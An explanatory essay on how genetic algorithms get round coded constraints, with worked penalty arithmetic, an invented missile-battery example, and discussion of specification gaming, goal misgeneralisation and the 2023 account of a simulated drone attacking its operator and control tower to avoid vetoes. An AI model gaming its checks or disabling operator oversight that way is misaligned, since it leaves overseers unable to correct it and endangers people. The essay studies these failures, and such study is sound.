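# How genetic algorithms get round their designers' constraints, and why safety limits on evolved systems are hard to guarantee

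## What is a genetic algorithm, and where can a designer's rule be put into it?

A genetic algorithm is a computer search method modelled on natural selection. It scores a population of candidate solutions to a problem, keeps the better ones, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. John Holland of the University of Michigan first described the method in the 1960s and gave it a theoretical basis in a 1975 book. Engineers have since used it to lay out circuits, draw up timetables and produce controllers, which are the programs or neural networks that turn a machine's sensor readings into actions.

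A designer who evolves a controller usually wants it to stay within limits as well as do its job. A delivery robot should reach the door without hitting anyone, and an armed drone should not attack its own side. These limits affect the search only through the rules that somebody has coded, and a candidate controller can satisfy the code while defeating its purpose. How easily that happens depends on how the search works and where in it the designer puts the rule.

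### The loop

Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the simplest version of the procedure:

1. Create a population of N candidates at random, each written as a string of bits (1s and 0s).
2. Score every candidate with the fitness function, a formula or test that measures how well it solves the problem.
3. Draw two parents at random, giving higher scorers a better chance. The same candidate can be a parent more than once.
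4. With some fixed probability, cross the parents over: cut both strings at the same random point and swap the tails. Otherwise copy them unchanged.
5. Mutate the two offspring by flipping each bit with a small probability, such as one in a thousand.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are N offspring, replace the old population with them, and return to step 2.

Each pass is a generation, and a run typically lasts from 50 to 500 generations or more.

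One of Mitchell's examples is a robot that must find its way to an exit. Each move is coded by two bits (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a string of 200 bits describes 100 moves. Four moves are enough to show how the loop works. Suppose the exit is three squares forward and one square to the right of the start, on an open floor, and the score is 8 minus the number of steps left between the robot and the exit after its fourth move.

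| Generation | Candidate | Bits | Moves | Steps from exit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 10 00 01 | forward, forward, backward, left | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 10 01 10 | right, forward, left, forward | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 01 10 10 | forward, left, forward, forward | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 00 00 11 01 | backward, backward, right, left | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 10 10 10 | right, forward, forward, forward | 0 | 8 |
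| 2 | 6 | 10 01 01 10 | forward, left, left, forward | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 10 11 10 | forward, forward, right, forward | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 10 00 01 | right, forward, backward, left | 4 | 4 |

Suppose each candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, so candidate 4 has one chance in nine at each draw. In this example it is never drawn, and the draws pair candidate 2 with candidate 3 and candidate 1 with candidate 2. Cutting candidates 2 and 3 after the fourth bit and swapping the tails gives candidates 5 and 6. Cutting candidates 1 and 2 after the second bit and swapping the tails gives candidate 8 and a string that reads forward, forward, left, forward. A mutation flips the fifth bit of that string, which changes "left" to "right" and gives candidate 7. The average score has risen from 4.5 to 6 and two candidates reach the exit, although nothing in the program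 describes a route.

### Other forms of evolutionary search

Several groups arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, describe the groups' methods as dialects of one technology. The methods all run much the same loop but differ in what a candidate is and how the algorithm alters it.

In an evolution strategy, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed in Germany, a candidate is a list of real numbers. Mutation changes each number by a small random amount drawn from a bell curve. The width of the bell curve is also part of the candidate, so the size of the mutations evolves along with the solution.

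Genetic programming, which came later, evolves programs. It stores each program as a tree of operations. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another, so programs can grow and shrink during a run.

Other researchers evolve neural networks, in which simple units pass numbers to one another through weighted connections. Each candidate is usually a list of the weights, and sometimes it also specifies which units are connected.

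### Why engineers evolve controllers, and why they do it in simulation

Some behaviour is hard to program by hand. Mitchell gives the example of controlling a robot in a variable environment, where the program has to keep adapting. With evolution, the designer needs only a way to score behaviour. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls, so nobody has to work out how the legs should move. Eiben and Schoenauer add that conventional numerical methods sometimes do not apply, or fail because the problem has many separate peaks. They list control among the fields where evolution has succeeded in such conditions.

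A genetic algorithm needs a very large number of trials. A population of 100 candidates over 200 generations requires 20,000 trials, which would keep a physical robot busy for two weeks at one minute each. The first candidates are random, so many of them would drive into walls. According to *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019), real-world trials are slow, tedious and expensive, and they can harm the robot and its surroundings, including people. Engineers therefore usually evolve the controller in a simulator and transfer the result to the machine. They accept a reality gap, which is the difference between the controller's behavior in simulation and in the physical world.

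Lehman also points out that the simulated worlds of evolutionary robotics are nearly always bare. They typically contain walls and a few objects that the task requires, such as a light switch. There is nothing of value for a robot to break, so a limit on harm has no effect until the designer adds the things it is supposed to protect.

### Four places for a rule

*Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* (Coello Coello, 2002) points out that evolutionary algorithms are unconstrained by default. No step of the basic loop forbids anything. Suppose the square one step forward and one step right of the robot's start has wet paint on it, and the robot must keep off it. Candidates 2, 5 and 8 all drive across that square. Candidate 5 still scores 8, the same as candidate 7, because the score depends only on where the robot ends up.

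One remedy is to change the *representation*, the scheme by which a string stands for behaviour. The designer could fix the first two moves as "forward" and let the remaining bits choose only between "forward" and "right". No string can then encode a route over the paint. Coello Coello describes more general devices, including crossover and mutation operators that always produce permitted offspring from permitted candidates, and decoders, which treat the string as instructions for building a permitted solution. Where it is available, this is the firmest of the four options, because the search cannot produce anything the representation cannot express. But the designer must know in advance which behaviour to leave out. That is easy with a list of moves but hard with a neural network, where no single weight corresponds to "drive over the paint". Coello Coello also warns that special representations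 do not readily carry over to other problems, even similar ones.

A designer can instead put the rule into the *fitness function* as a penalty, an amount subtracted from the score for each recorded breach. This is the most common method. With a penalty of 3, candidate 5 drops from 8 to 5 and falls behind candidate 7. A candidate that breaks the rule can still come out ahead if it scores high enough elsewhere, so the size of the penalty matters a good deal.

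A *filter* is stricter. It throws out any candidate that breaks the rule, or gives it a score of zero, which researchers call the "death penalty". This can discard useful moves along with the candidate. In the toy example, a filter would have removed candidate 2 in the first generation for crossing the paint. But candidate 7, which reaches the exit without crossing the paint, got its last three moves from candidate 2, one of them altered by mutation. In *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms*, Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022) criticise rejection in general for using no information from the candidates it discards and for requiring many evaluations.

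A filter also has to check every new candidate, even if its parents obeyed the rule. *Infeasibility and structural bias in Differential Evolution* (2019), a study of an evolutionary method that works on lists of numbers, calls ordinary variation operators "blind to constraints". Flipping the second bit of candidate 7, for example, changes its first move from "forward" to "right", which sends the robot over the paint. Lehman makes the same point about physical machines, where an arbitrary mutation of a safe controller may not be safe.

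The last place for a rule is outside the evolved part. A *runtime guard* is a separate component that checks the controller's actions during use and blocks those that break a rule. For the robot, it could be a cut-off that stops the wheels at the edge of the paint, whatever the string specifies. Rudner and Toner (2021) note in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that developers often deploy machine-learning models together with explicit rules against undesired behaviour. Lehman suggests that engineers could train a model to block unsafe actions by evolved robots, as others have done for other learning systems. A guard can work even if the controller has not learned the rule, but it needs sensors that detect the breach in time, and somebody still has to state the rule in a form a machine can apply.

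### The encoded constraint and the intended constraint

That last requirement holds in all four places, and it causes most of the trouble. The goal is what the controller is for, in this case reaching the exit. The intended constraint is the limit the designer has in mind, in this case not spoiling the paint. The encoded constraint is the check that the computer actually performs.

Suppose that, to save time, the simulator records the robot's position only after the first and third moves, and that the penalty relies on this record. The painted square is two steps from the start, so a robot that moves one square at a time can be on it only after an even number of moves. The check therefore never detects a breach, whatever route the robot takes, and the designer's rule has no effect even though the computer applies it as written. Candidate 5 keeps its score of 8, and the log contains no breaches.

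Rudner and Toner use similar terms for machine learning in general. Their *ideal specification* is a hypothetical description of everything the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room without breaking it or anything else. The *design specification* is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The *revealed specification* is how the system behaves in use. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2017), made the gap between these specifications measurable in a set of small test worlds. Each world has a reward that the learning program receives and a performance function, hidden from the program, that scores the behaviour the researchers wanted. Outside a test world the designer rarely has that second function, because anyone who could write it down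 would use it as the fitness function.

### Specification gaming, side effects and failures to learn

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call this reward hacking. In one of their examples, the task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The program learned to flip the red block upside down instead. It learned from rewards, not by evolution, but a fitness function based on the same measurement would have the same flaw. By extension, a candidate games a constraint when it passes the encoded check but still does what the check was meant to prevent.

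A harmful side effect differs from specification gaming because the goal is met. Lehman gives the example of a robot that reaches its destination but knocks over an expensive vase on the way, when its fitness function includes nothing about vases. By contrast, a cleaning robot that earns fitness for each mess it clears up, and makes new messes in order to clear them, is gaming its specification because the office never gets clean. The distinction is not sharp, and Lehman allows that the missing penalty for the vase could count as a mistake in the fitness function.

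An ordinary failure to learn shows up in the score. Even with a correct fitness function, the search can settle on a local optimum, a solution that scores higher than all its near variants but well below the best solution.

With limits, a designer can tell these cases apart by checking what the evaluator recorded. The evaluator is everything that produces the score, including the simulator. If the designer wrote no rule about paint, tyre marks across it are a side effect. If the evaluator recorded the breach and the candidate still scored highest, the search found nothing better or the penalty was too small. If there was a rule and the paint is spoiled but the evaluator recorded no breach, the candidate has gamed the rule, and the designer's record wrongly shows that the rule was kept.

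Some problems of this sort would remain even with a correct specification. DeepMind (2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained on a correct specification keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

A genetic algorithm has no plan, although words such as "gaming", "cheating" and "getting round" suggest one. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity". Candidate 5 crossed the paint because crossover joined the first half of one route to the second half of another, and the result happened to score 8. Eiben and Schoenauer observe that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm contains, so the purpose behind a rule has no influence on which candidates survive. Selection multiplies whatever scores well, whether it is a loophole or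 an intended solution.

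## How could evolution get round the rule "do not attack friendly targets"?

An evolved controller for an armed drone or a missile battery would need a rule against attacking its own side. The worry is that evolution could produce a controller that satisfies the coded version of this rule and attacks friends anyway, while the designer sees nothing wrong in the results. The argument for this has five premises:

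1. Selection responds only to the measured score.
2. The rule affects the score only through its encoded test.
3. The encoded test and the intended rule disagree about some behaviours.
4. Some of those behaviours score higher than anything that keeps the intended rule, and crossover and mutation can produce them.
5. The designer inspects the scores and a limited sample of behaviour.

If all five hold, the search can produce a controller that passes the test but breaks the intended rule, and the designer may approve it.

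### How strong the premises are

A genetic algorithm selects candidates only by their score, so a rule in the fitness function or a filter can affect the search only through the test that encodes it.

For a robot on a small grid, a program can check every square at every step, so the test may match the intended rule exactly. "Friendly" is harder to test because a weapon in the field cannot observe which side an aircraft is on. It must rely on radio replies, radar returns and flight plans, all of which are sometimes missing or wrong, so the test is almost certain to disagree with the rule in some cases. This can be avoided in simulation, where the computer created the aircraft and has a record of their sides.

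Most of the weight falls on the claim that breaking the intended rule can raise the score. Call the set of behaviours that pass the encoded test E, and the set that keep the intended rule I. The loopholes are the behaviours in E but not in I. Selection favours a loophole when

*best reachable score in E but outside I > best reachable score in both E and I*

Whether evolution gets round the rule is an empirical matter, but there is a general reason to expect it fairly often. Designers write rules for situations in which breaking them would bring an advantage, since a rule with no drawbacks hardly needs enforcing. Identifying a target takes time, for example, and holding fire on a doubtful one may let an enemy through. If the test misses a breach of this kind, the design scores higher because it has saved time. Evolution may still fail to get round the rule, either because the best design happens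 to be a safe one or because every design on the way to the loophole scores badly and dies out.

How closely the designer looks is also an empirical question. A designer who watched a few replays and saw friendly aircraft crashing would not approve the controller. So the first four premises support the claim that evolution can get round the rule, and the fifth is needed only for the claim that nobody notices.

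The argument does not require intent. Nor does it make the failure inevitable or give any estimate of how common it is.

### An air-defence example

Suppose engineers evolve a controller for a missile battery that protects an airfield. In each simulated raid, eight hostile and two friendly aircraft approach. The battery can query an aircraft by radio, which takes a few seconds. The computer labels the aircraft "friendly" if it replies and "hostile" if it doesn't. Aircraft that haven't been queried stay "unidentified". The controller decides which aircraft to query and when to fire, and it earns 10 points for each hostile aircraft it destroys before the aircraft reaches the airfield.

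The engineers encode the rule as a strict filter that gives a score of zero to any controller that fires at an aircraft labelled "friendly". The table gives invented results for five controllers in a typical raid. Too small a penalty cannot explain these results, because breaking the encoded rule never raises a controller's score.

| Controller | Hostile aircraft destroyed | Score | Recorded breaches | Friendly aircraft lost |
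|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries every aircraft, spares friendly ones and holds fire near them | 6 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Queries every aircraft and fires at all of them | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Queries no aircraft and fires at all of them | 8 | 80 | 0 | 2 |
| Queries every aircraft and fires only at hostile ones, even with a friendly one alongside | 7 | 70 | 0 | 1 |
| Queries no aircraft, spares those from the south and holds fire near them | 7 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

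The engineers want the careful controller in the first row. It lets two hostile aircraft through, one because it spends time on queries and one because it waits for a friendly aircraft to get clear of the target. Three other controllers score higher and have equally clean records.

The controller that never sends a query scores highest. All ten aircraft stay unidentified, so the filter never applies, and the battery shoots them all down, including the two friendly ones.

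Selection could reach this design in small steps, and the filter would help it along. Suppose that early controllers are clumsy and fire at one in ten of the friendly aircraft they have identified. Suppose also that each evaluation consists of 20 raids, so that every controller meets 40 friendly aircraft, and that a single breach anywhere in the evaluation reduces the whole score to zero. If a controller queries a fraction *q* of the aircraft, its chance of finishing without a recorded breach is

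*(1 − 0.1q)*<sup>40</sup>

A controller that queries every aircraft has a 1.5% chance of keeping its score. One that queries half of them has a 13% chance, and one that queries none is certain to keep it. Each mutation that reduces querying therefore makes a zero less likely and saves time, so the rule meant to protect friendly aircraft favours controllers that don't identify them. A controller that never fired at a "friendly" label would also be certain to keep its score, but it would lose time on the queries.

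The controller in the fourth row always aims at a hostile aircraft, but the explosion also brings down a friendly one flying alongside. The filter checks only the target's label, so it records no breach. Whether this breaks the intended rule depends on what the engineers meant by "attack", but they would probably not accept losing one friendly aircraft per raid.

Suppose the engineers notice the missing queries and tighten the rule, so that the battery may fire only at aircraft labelled "hostile". A controller could then query each aircraft while it is still out of radio range. When no reply comes, the computer labels the aircraft "hostile" and the battery may fire.

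A better repair is to ignore the labels and use the simulator's own record of the aircraft, giving a score of zero to any controller that causes the loss of a friendly one. The controller that never queries and spares nobody now scores zero, as does the one that fires with friendly aircraft alongside. The careful controller still scores 60, but the controller in the last row wins with 70.

The controller wins because, in every test raid, the friendly aircraft happen to return from the south. It spares whatever comes from that direction and fires at everything else, so it spends no time on queries. In service, bad weather diverts a friendly aircraft, which comes in from the north, and the battery fires at it. The engineers could not have seen this problem in the test results, because the controller never broke the intended rule during the tests.

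Competent engineers would probably vary the direction of approach, because the flaw is easy to spot in such a simple example. But a real controller might respond to dozens of sensor readings, and evolution could exploit any regularity in the tests in the same way as the southern approach. The engineers would have to think of every regularity that matters, because missing one can be enough for evolution to get round the rule.

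### Why the loophole is often easier to find

A search without foresight can find an unintended solution before the intended one because, as Lehman and colleagues observe, exploiting a loophole in the score is often functionally simpler than doing what the designer wanted. One of the cases they collected involves no cheating, but it shows how much the relative number of solutions of each kind matters.

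Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers to drive small physical robots towards a light. Each robot had two motorised wheels and two light sensors. A well-known solution from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* connects each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, and makes that wheel turn faster when the sensor detects more light. If the light is on the left, the left sensor detects more light, so the right wheel speeds up and the robot turns left. Watson and Ficici let evolution set the strengths of the connections between sensors and wheels to see whether it would find Braitenberg's design.

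The evolved robots reached the light, but often in ways other than Braitenberg's. Some backed into it. Others spun in lopsided loops, which tightened or widened with the light and so carried them towards it. Watson and Ficici found that a very large part of the space of possible connection strengths produces spinning, while Braitenberg's design takes up a tiny part because it requires a delicate balance between slight turns in each direction.

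Suppose that one random candidate in 100 has the unintended solution and one in 10,000 has the intended one. A first generation of 100 random candidates then has a 63% chance of containing at least one with the unintended solution, and a 1% chance of containing one with the intended solution. Selection starts copying whichever solution is present, so by the time a mutation produces the intended one, it may have to compete with a refined version of the unintended one. These odds apply only to the random first generation. If partial versions of the intended solution already score well, evolution can move towards it gradually, however rare the complete solution is among random candidates.

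In the air-defence example, many different controllers would send no queries, because the query signal only has to stay below the level that triggers the radio. Careful identification requires the controller to send the query in time, wait, read the reply and hold fire if the reply is friendly. A controller that does only some of this gains little from it.

Watson and Ficici's robots did what their makers asked, in some respects better than Braitenberg's design. Spinning still worked at high motor speeds, coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. Lehman and colleagues therefore class it as a legitimate solution. The experiment supports only the claim that search tends to find solutions that are common among the possible candidates. Whether a common solution is harmful depends on the task.

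### Rules for military robots: the 2008 report

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, discusses both explicit rules and evolution. Parts of it come close to the argument above, but it does not combine them in the same way.

They begin their discussion of explicit rules with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. In one of their examples, a robot hands someone a glass of water without knowing that it is contaminated. In another, a criminal divides a bombing among several robots so that none of them can recognise the harm. They conclude that a robot "may follow the rules perfectly but still produce terrible consequences". They also think that one of the biggest challenges is to make a robot recognise when a rule applies. The battery that never sends a query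 also fails to recognise when its rule applies, but selection has rewarded that failure.

Their passage on evolution discusses genetic algorithms and the idea of using moral performance as the fitness criterion. They say this criterion is hard to represent in a computer without circularity, because "survival of the most moral" requires somebody to define "most moral". The difficulty is the gap between what designers mean and what they can encode. The passage does not suggest that evolution would exploit this gap, or that it could defeat a rule the designer had managed to write down.

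Elsewhere, Lin and colleagues consider robots that learn. They assume that such a robot can revise its methods but cannot overwrite the laws of war or its rules of engagement, which are the orders that specify when it may use force. They make this assumption to settle who is responsible for a robot's actions, and it may be enough for that purpose, but it is incomplete as a safeguard. The controllers in the air-defence example needed only freedom over their methods to get round the rule, because they changed the circumstances in which it applied and left the rule itself unaltered.

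The rule also depends on what "attack" means. Under the laws of war, as Lin and colleagues explain, soldiers must not intentionally harm noncombatants, but an attack that foreseeably harms some of them can be lawful if the harm is unintended, proportionate and kept as small as possible. An evolved controller has no intentions, so a test cannot judge it by them. If the test checks only where the controller aims, it will pass a battery that fires at an enemy with friends alongside. If it measures the harm done, somebody has to decide how much is too much. Lin and colleagues note that a robot may need exact numbers for this and that nobody has settled them.

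### How close real systems have come

Engineers have evolved tactical controllers since at least the early 1990s. *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Schultz and Grefenstette, 1992) describes SAMUEL, a system built at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Each candidate in SAMUEL is a set of if-then rules that turn sensor readings into actions. One rule is to go straight if the vehicle's goal is roughly ahead and nothing is close in front. The system scores each set over multiple simulated episodes.

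One of its tasks was a dogfight against a single enemy aircraft that followed fixed rules. A candidate received the full payoff for destroying the enemy, part of it for a draw and nothing if the enemy destroyed it. Random manoeuvres won about 40% of the time, and after 50 generations the success rate was 83%. The aircraft had six inputs: its own turning rate, the elapsed time, and the range, bearing, heading and speed of the opponent. None of them indicated which side the other aircraft was on, so the evolved rules had no means of telling friend from foe. The experiment contained no friendly aircraft and no rule about them, so it could not have shown a controller getting round such a rule.

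A limit can also change when a designer turns it into a score. In another task, an underwater vehicle had to cross a minefield and reach a meeting point without hitting a mine or running out of fuel. Success earned a payoff of 1. Failure earned 50 / (50 + *range*), where *range* was the distance to the goal when the episode ended. A failed run therefore earned partial credit for ending near the goal, whether the vehicle had hit a mine or run out of fuel. A vehicle that hit a mine 60 units from the goal earned 0.45, while one that ran out of fuel 500 units away earned only 0.09, although an owner who wanted the vehicle back would prefer the second outcome.

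The partial credit did no visible harm in this case. Simple rules written by hand succeeded in 8% of trials, and after 100 generations the evolved rules succeeded in 96%. The success rate fell to 46% when Schultz and Grefenstette doubled the number of mines from 25 to 50. They partly blame the coarse, noisy sonar for this sensitivity to mine density. The drop is an ordinary failure outside the training conditions rather than a loophole, but tests with only 25 mines would not have revealed it.

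The Naval Research Laboratory later took part in work on real drone navigation. In *Incremental Evolution of Autonomous Controllers for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Barlow, Oh and Grant used genetic programming to evolve controllers that find a radar, fly to it and circle it, while a conventional autopilot did the low-level flying. Barlow and Oh suggest surveillance and radar jamming as possible uses in a later chapter, *Evolved Navigation Control for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. The controllers had no weapon to fire, so they didn't need a rule against attacking friendly targets.

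The designers did have a safety limit. They wanted changes in the roll angle, the sideways tilt of the aircraft, to be rare and small, because frequent or sharp changes can make flight unstable. But the formula they used added a penalty only when the roll angle changed by more than 10 degrees from one second to the next. A controller that rocked the aircraft between 20 and 30 degrees every second would change the angle by exactly 10 degrees each time and avoid the penalty. A separate measure rewarded level flight, but only when the drone was more than ten nautical miles from the radar. Closer in, no measure penalized the rocking. This follows from the formulas and is not evidence that any controller behaved that way. It does show how easily an encoded test can fail to match the limit it is meant to enforce, even in careful work by people who meant to fly the result.

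A designer can watch very little of an evolutionary run. In the same project, Barlow and colleagues scored each controller over 30 simulated four-hour flights. A run of 600 generations, with 500 controllers in each, comes to about 9 million flights, or more than 4,000 years of flying time. Real flights are too costly and risky to run on this scale, as Barlow and Oh point out, so most of the evidence about an evolved controller has to come from simulation.

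Automated weapons have killed friendly soldiers, but these incidents do not support the argument about evolution. Lin and colleagues report that a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine soldiers on its own side and wounding 14. They also mention early reports that armed SWORDS robots in Iraq had pointed their guns at friendly soldiers without a command. Later reports denied this but admitted malfunctions during development. Lin and colleagues do not describe any of these machines as evolved. SAMUEL's dogfight included no friendly aircraft and Barlow's drones carried no weapons, so none of these systems is an example of an evolved weapon controller attacking its own side. The argument that evolution could produce such a controller therefore rests on its premises and on how evolved systems have behaved in other tasks.

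A well-known story from 2023, recounted in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023), seems to supply the missing case. On June 1 the *Guardian* reported that an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The source was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In Hamilton's account, the drone earned points by destroying air defences, and a human operator could veto its attacks. Because vetoes meant fewer points, the drone killed the operator. After it was told not to do that, it destroyed the control tower the operator used to send the vetoes.

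The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then said that the story was a thought experiment and that nobody needed to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome". The story is therefore not evidence that the failure occurs, and it is not specifically about evolution, since it would fit any method that trains a drone to collect points. Its second half still illustrates the argument closely. The rule protects the operator in order to keep the drone under control, and attacking the tower satisfies the rule but defeats that purpose. The story differs from the argument in that nobody could overlook the failure.

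Wood argues that if the story had been true, the test would have worked, because a drone that fired on its operator would fail the review that the US Department of Defense requires for autonomous weapons. Wood also notes that military planners want autonomous systems to find new ways of completing a mission, and that designers and testers are responsible for weeding out the unacceptable ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who takes a bad result in a simulation as proof that the technology is hopeless, but it depends on the bad behaviour appearing during the tests. Testing would miss the fault in the battery that spares whatever comes from the south, because the battery would respond correctly to every raid in its test set.

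## Do penalties and bans keep evolution inside a limit?

Engineers have built limits into evolutionary search for decades, and they have better tools than the simple filter in the air-defence example. Used well, these tools stop a candidate from gaining an advantage by breaking a limit, but only if the evaluator records the breach. Making the penalty more severe has no effect on breaches that go unrecorded.

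### The arithmetic of a penalty

The usual way to write a constrained problem is

*maximise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0*

Here *x* is a candidate, *f(x)* measures how well it does its job, and *g(x)* measures how far it goes past the limit. For example, if a drone must not fly above 120 metres, *g(x)* is its greatest height in metres minus 120. Researchers call a candidate *feasible* if *g(x)* is zero or less, and *infeasible* otherwise.

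A genetic algorithm normally compares candidates by a single score, so the designer combines the two measures:

*F(x) = f(x) − w · max(0, g(x))*

The weight *w* sets the size of the penalty. A drone that reaches 130 metres loses 10*w* points. One that stays at 50 metres gets no bonus, because the "max" turns negative values of *g(x)* into zero. Coello Coello traces the idea of a penalty to work by Courant in the 1940s.

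Take a missile battery that faces 100 attackers in each mission. Let *f* be the average number of attackers it stops per mission, and *g* the average number of friendly aircraft it hits. A cautious controller stops 80 attackers and hits no friends, so it scores 80 whatever the weight. An aggressive controller stops 95 and hits 0.5 friends per mission, so it scores 95 − 0.5*w* and wins whenever *w* is below 30. In general, the penalty makes a breach unprofitable only if

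*w > extra attackers stopped ÷ friendly aircraft hit*

For the aggressive controller, the weight has to exceed 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30. If the controller hits only one friend per 1,000 missions, the weight has to exceed 15 ÷ 0.001 = 15,000. The table gives the scores for three weights and includes a controller whose hits the evaluator fails to record.

| Controller | Attackers stopped | Friends hit | Hits recorded | Score, *w* = 10 | Score, *w* = 10,000 | Score, *w* = 20,000 |
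|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Aggressive | 95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90 | −4,905 | −9,905 |
| Rarely hits friends | 95 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 94.99 | 85 | 75 |
| Hits friends unrecorded | 95 | 0.5 | 0 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Even with a penalty weight of 10,000, the controller that rarely hits friendly aircraft still beats the cautious one by 85 to 80. The weight makes one friendly aircraft worth 10,000 attackers, so the score still trades one against the other. A designer who means "never" has to set the weight so high that no gain can offset a recorded breach.

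A large enough penalty weight ranks every controller with a recorded hit below every controller without one. In an evaluation of *N* missions, the smallest breach the evaluator can record is a single hit, an average of 1/*N* per mission. A controller can gain at most 100 attackers per mission in return, so any weight above 100*N* is enough. For 1,000 missions, that is any weight above 100,000.

The controller in the last row gets no penalty at any weight, because the evaluator multiplies *w* by recorded breaches, and it recorded none for this controller.

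### Why a very severe penalty can stall the search

A severe penalty can prevent the search from finding good designs, including feasible ones, so an enormous weight is not always the best choice.

*An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998) tests penalties on a standard engineering problem. The task is to choose four dimensions of a welded beam to minimise its cost while meeting five constraints, including limits on stress. Deb ran a genetic algorithm 50 times for each of several penalty weights, with a population of 80 over 500 generations. Thirteen of the 50 runs with a weight of 1 never found a beam that met every constraint. With large weights, every run found one, but in most cases the best beam cost over 50% more than the best known design.

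Deb attributes this to the large advantage that the first feasible candidate has over the infeasible ones around it. Selection fills the population with its copies before other feasible candidates appear, so the search settles near that candidate only because it came first.

A severe penalty can also keep the search from reaching good designs when the intermediate designs are bad. For example, an air-defense battery might hold its fire whenever a friendly aircraft is in the sky. A better design would fire even then, after checking that no friendly aircraft is near the target. This change might take two mutations. One removes the hold, which by itself makes the battery hit friendly aircraft, and the other adds the check, which by itself only wastes time. Under a ban, designs with only one of the mutations soon die out, so both have to appear in the same offspring. If each mutation has a 1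 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any one offspring, a run with 20,000 offspring has only about a 2% chance of producing the better design.

Suppose a milder penalty lets batteries with the first mutation keep ten places in a population of 100. Each generation then has about a 1% chance of producing a battery with both mutations, and the chance of getting one within 200 generations is 87%. *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) describes infeasible regions as potential "bridges" between feasible ones. In a simulator, crossing such a bridge harms nobody as long as the final design is feasible.

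The same paper explains why a good weight is hard to choose. When one candidate scores better and another breaches the constraint less, there is a critical weight at which their ranking reverses. In the example above, the critical weights against the cautious controller are 30 and 15,000. If *w* is below all the critical weights in a population, the constraint doesn't affect the ranking. If *w* is above all of them, a smaller breach always counts for more than better performance, and raising *w* further doesn't change the ranking. The useful range lies in between, but it differs from problem to problem and shifts as the population changes.

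Coello Coello gives the traditional advice, known as the minimum penalty rule, to keep the penalty just high enough that breaking the constraint doesn't improve a design's overall score. One reason is that the best feasible design often lies at the edge of what the constraint allows, and a heavy penalty drives the population away from that edge. The rule is sensible for designing a cheap beam, but it leaves little margin when the constraint is a safety limit, because a designer who underestimates how much a breach can improve the score will set the penalty too low.

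Designers often compromise by changing the penalty weight during the run. According to Coello Coello, one well-known scheme that raises the penalty with each generation usually ended either on an infeasible solution or on a feasible one far from the best. Runarsson and Yao point out that a low early penalty draws the population towards the design that would be best without the constraint, which may be far from the best one that satisfies it. Other schemes adapt the weight to results. One by Bean and Hadj-Alouane raises it when the best candidate has been infeasible for several generations in a row, and lowers it when the best candidate has been feasible in all of them. The designer must choose how many generations to wait and how sharply to adjust the weight.

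How a penalty measures a violation matters as well as how heavily it weights it. Coello Coello reports guidelines from earlier experiments, which found that penalties based on the distance from feasibility work better than penalties that only count broken constraints. For example, a penalty that counts friendly aircraft hit scores a near miss the same as a missile that passes far away. If the evaluator also measures how close each missile comes to friendly aircraft, selection can favour a safer margin before a hit occurs. However, the designer has then added a second rule, about distance, which can differ from the intended one in new ways.

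### Methods that do without a weight

Rejecting every infeasible candidate is the simplest alternative, but it can make the search stagnate. In one of Deb's test problems, only about 0.7% of the search space is feasible, so a random population of 50 has a 70% chance of containing no feasible candidate. Every candidate then scores zero, and selection cannot favour those that are closer to being feasible.

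Deb's own method avoids this with three rules for comparing two candidates:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one that does the job better wins.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller breach wins.

The cautious controller now beats the one that hits a friend once in 1,000 missions, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight, because the rules never trade performance against breaches. The third rule guides the search even before it has found a feasible solution. On the problem with the tiny feasible region, all 50 of Deb's runs found a feasible solution. An older method that used a penalty weight failed in 11 of 50 runs when the weight was 1.

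The first feasible candidates can still take over the population, because they beat every infeasible candidate. Deb therefore adds *niching*, which compares two feasible candidates only if their designs are similar, so that different kinds of design can survive. With niching, a special mutation operator and longer runs, all 50 runs on the welded beam came within 0.1% of the best known cost. This result also depended on storing the beam's dimensions as real numbers and using a crossover operator designed for them. When Deb stored the dimensions as bits, no run with the same rules came within 50% of the best known cost, with or without niching.

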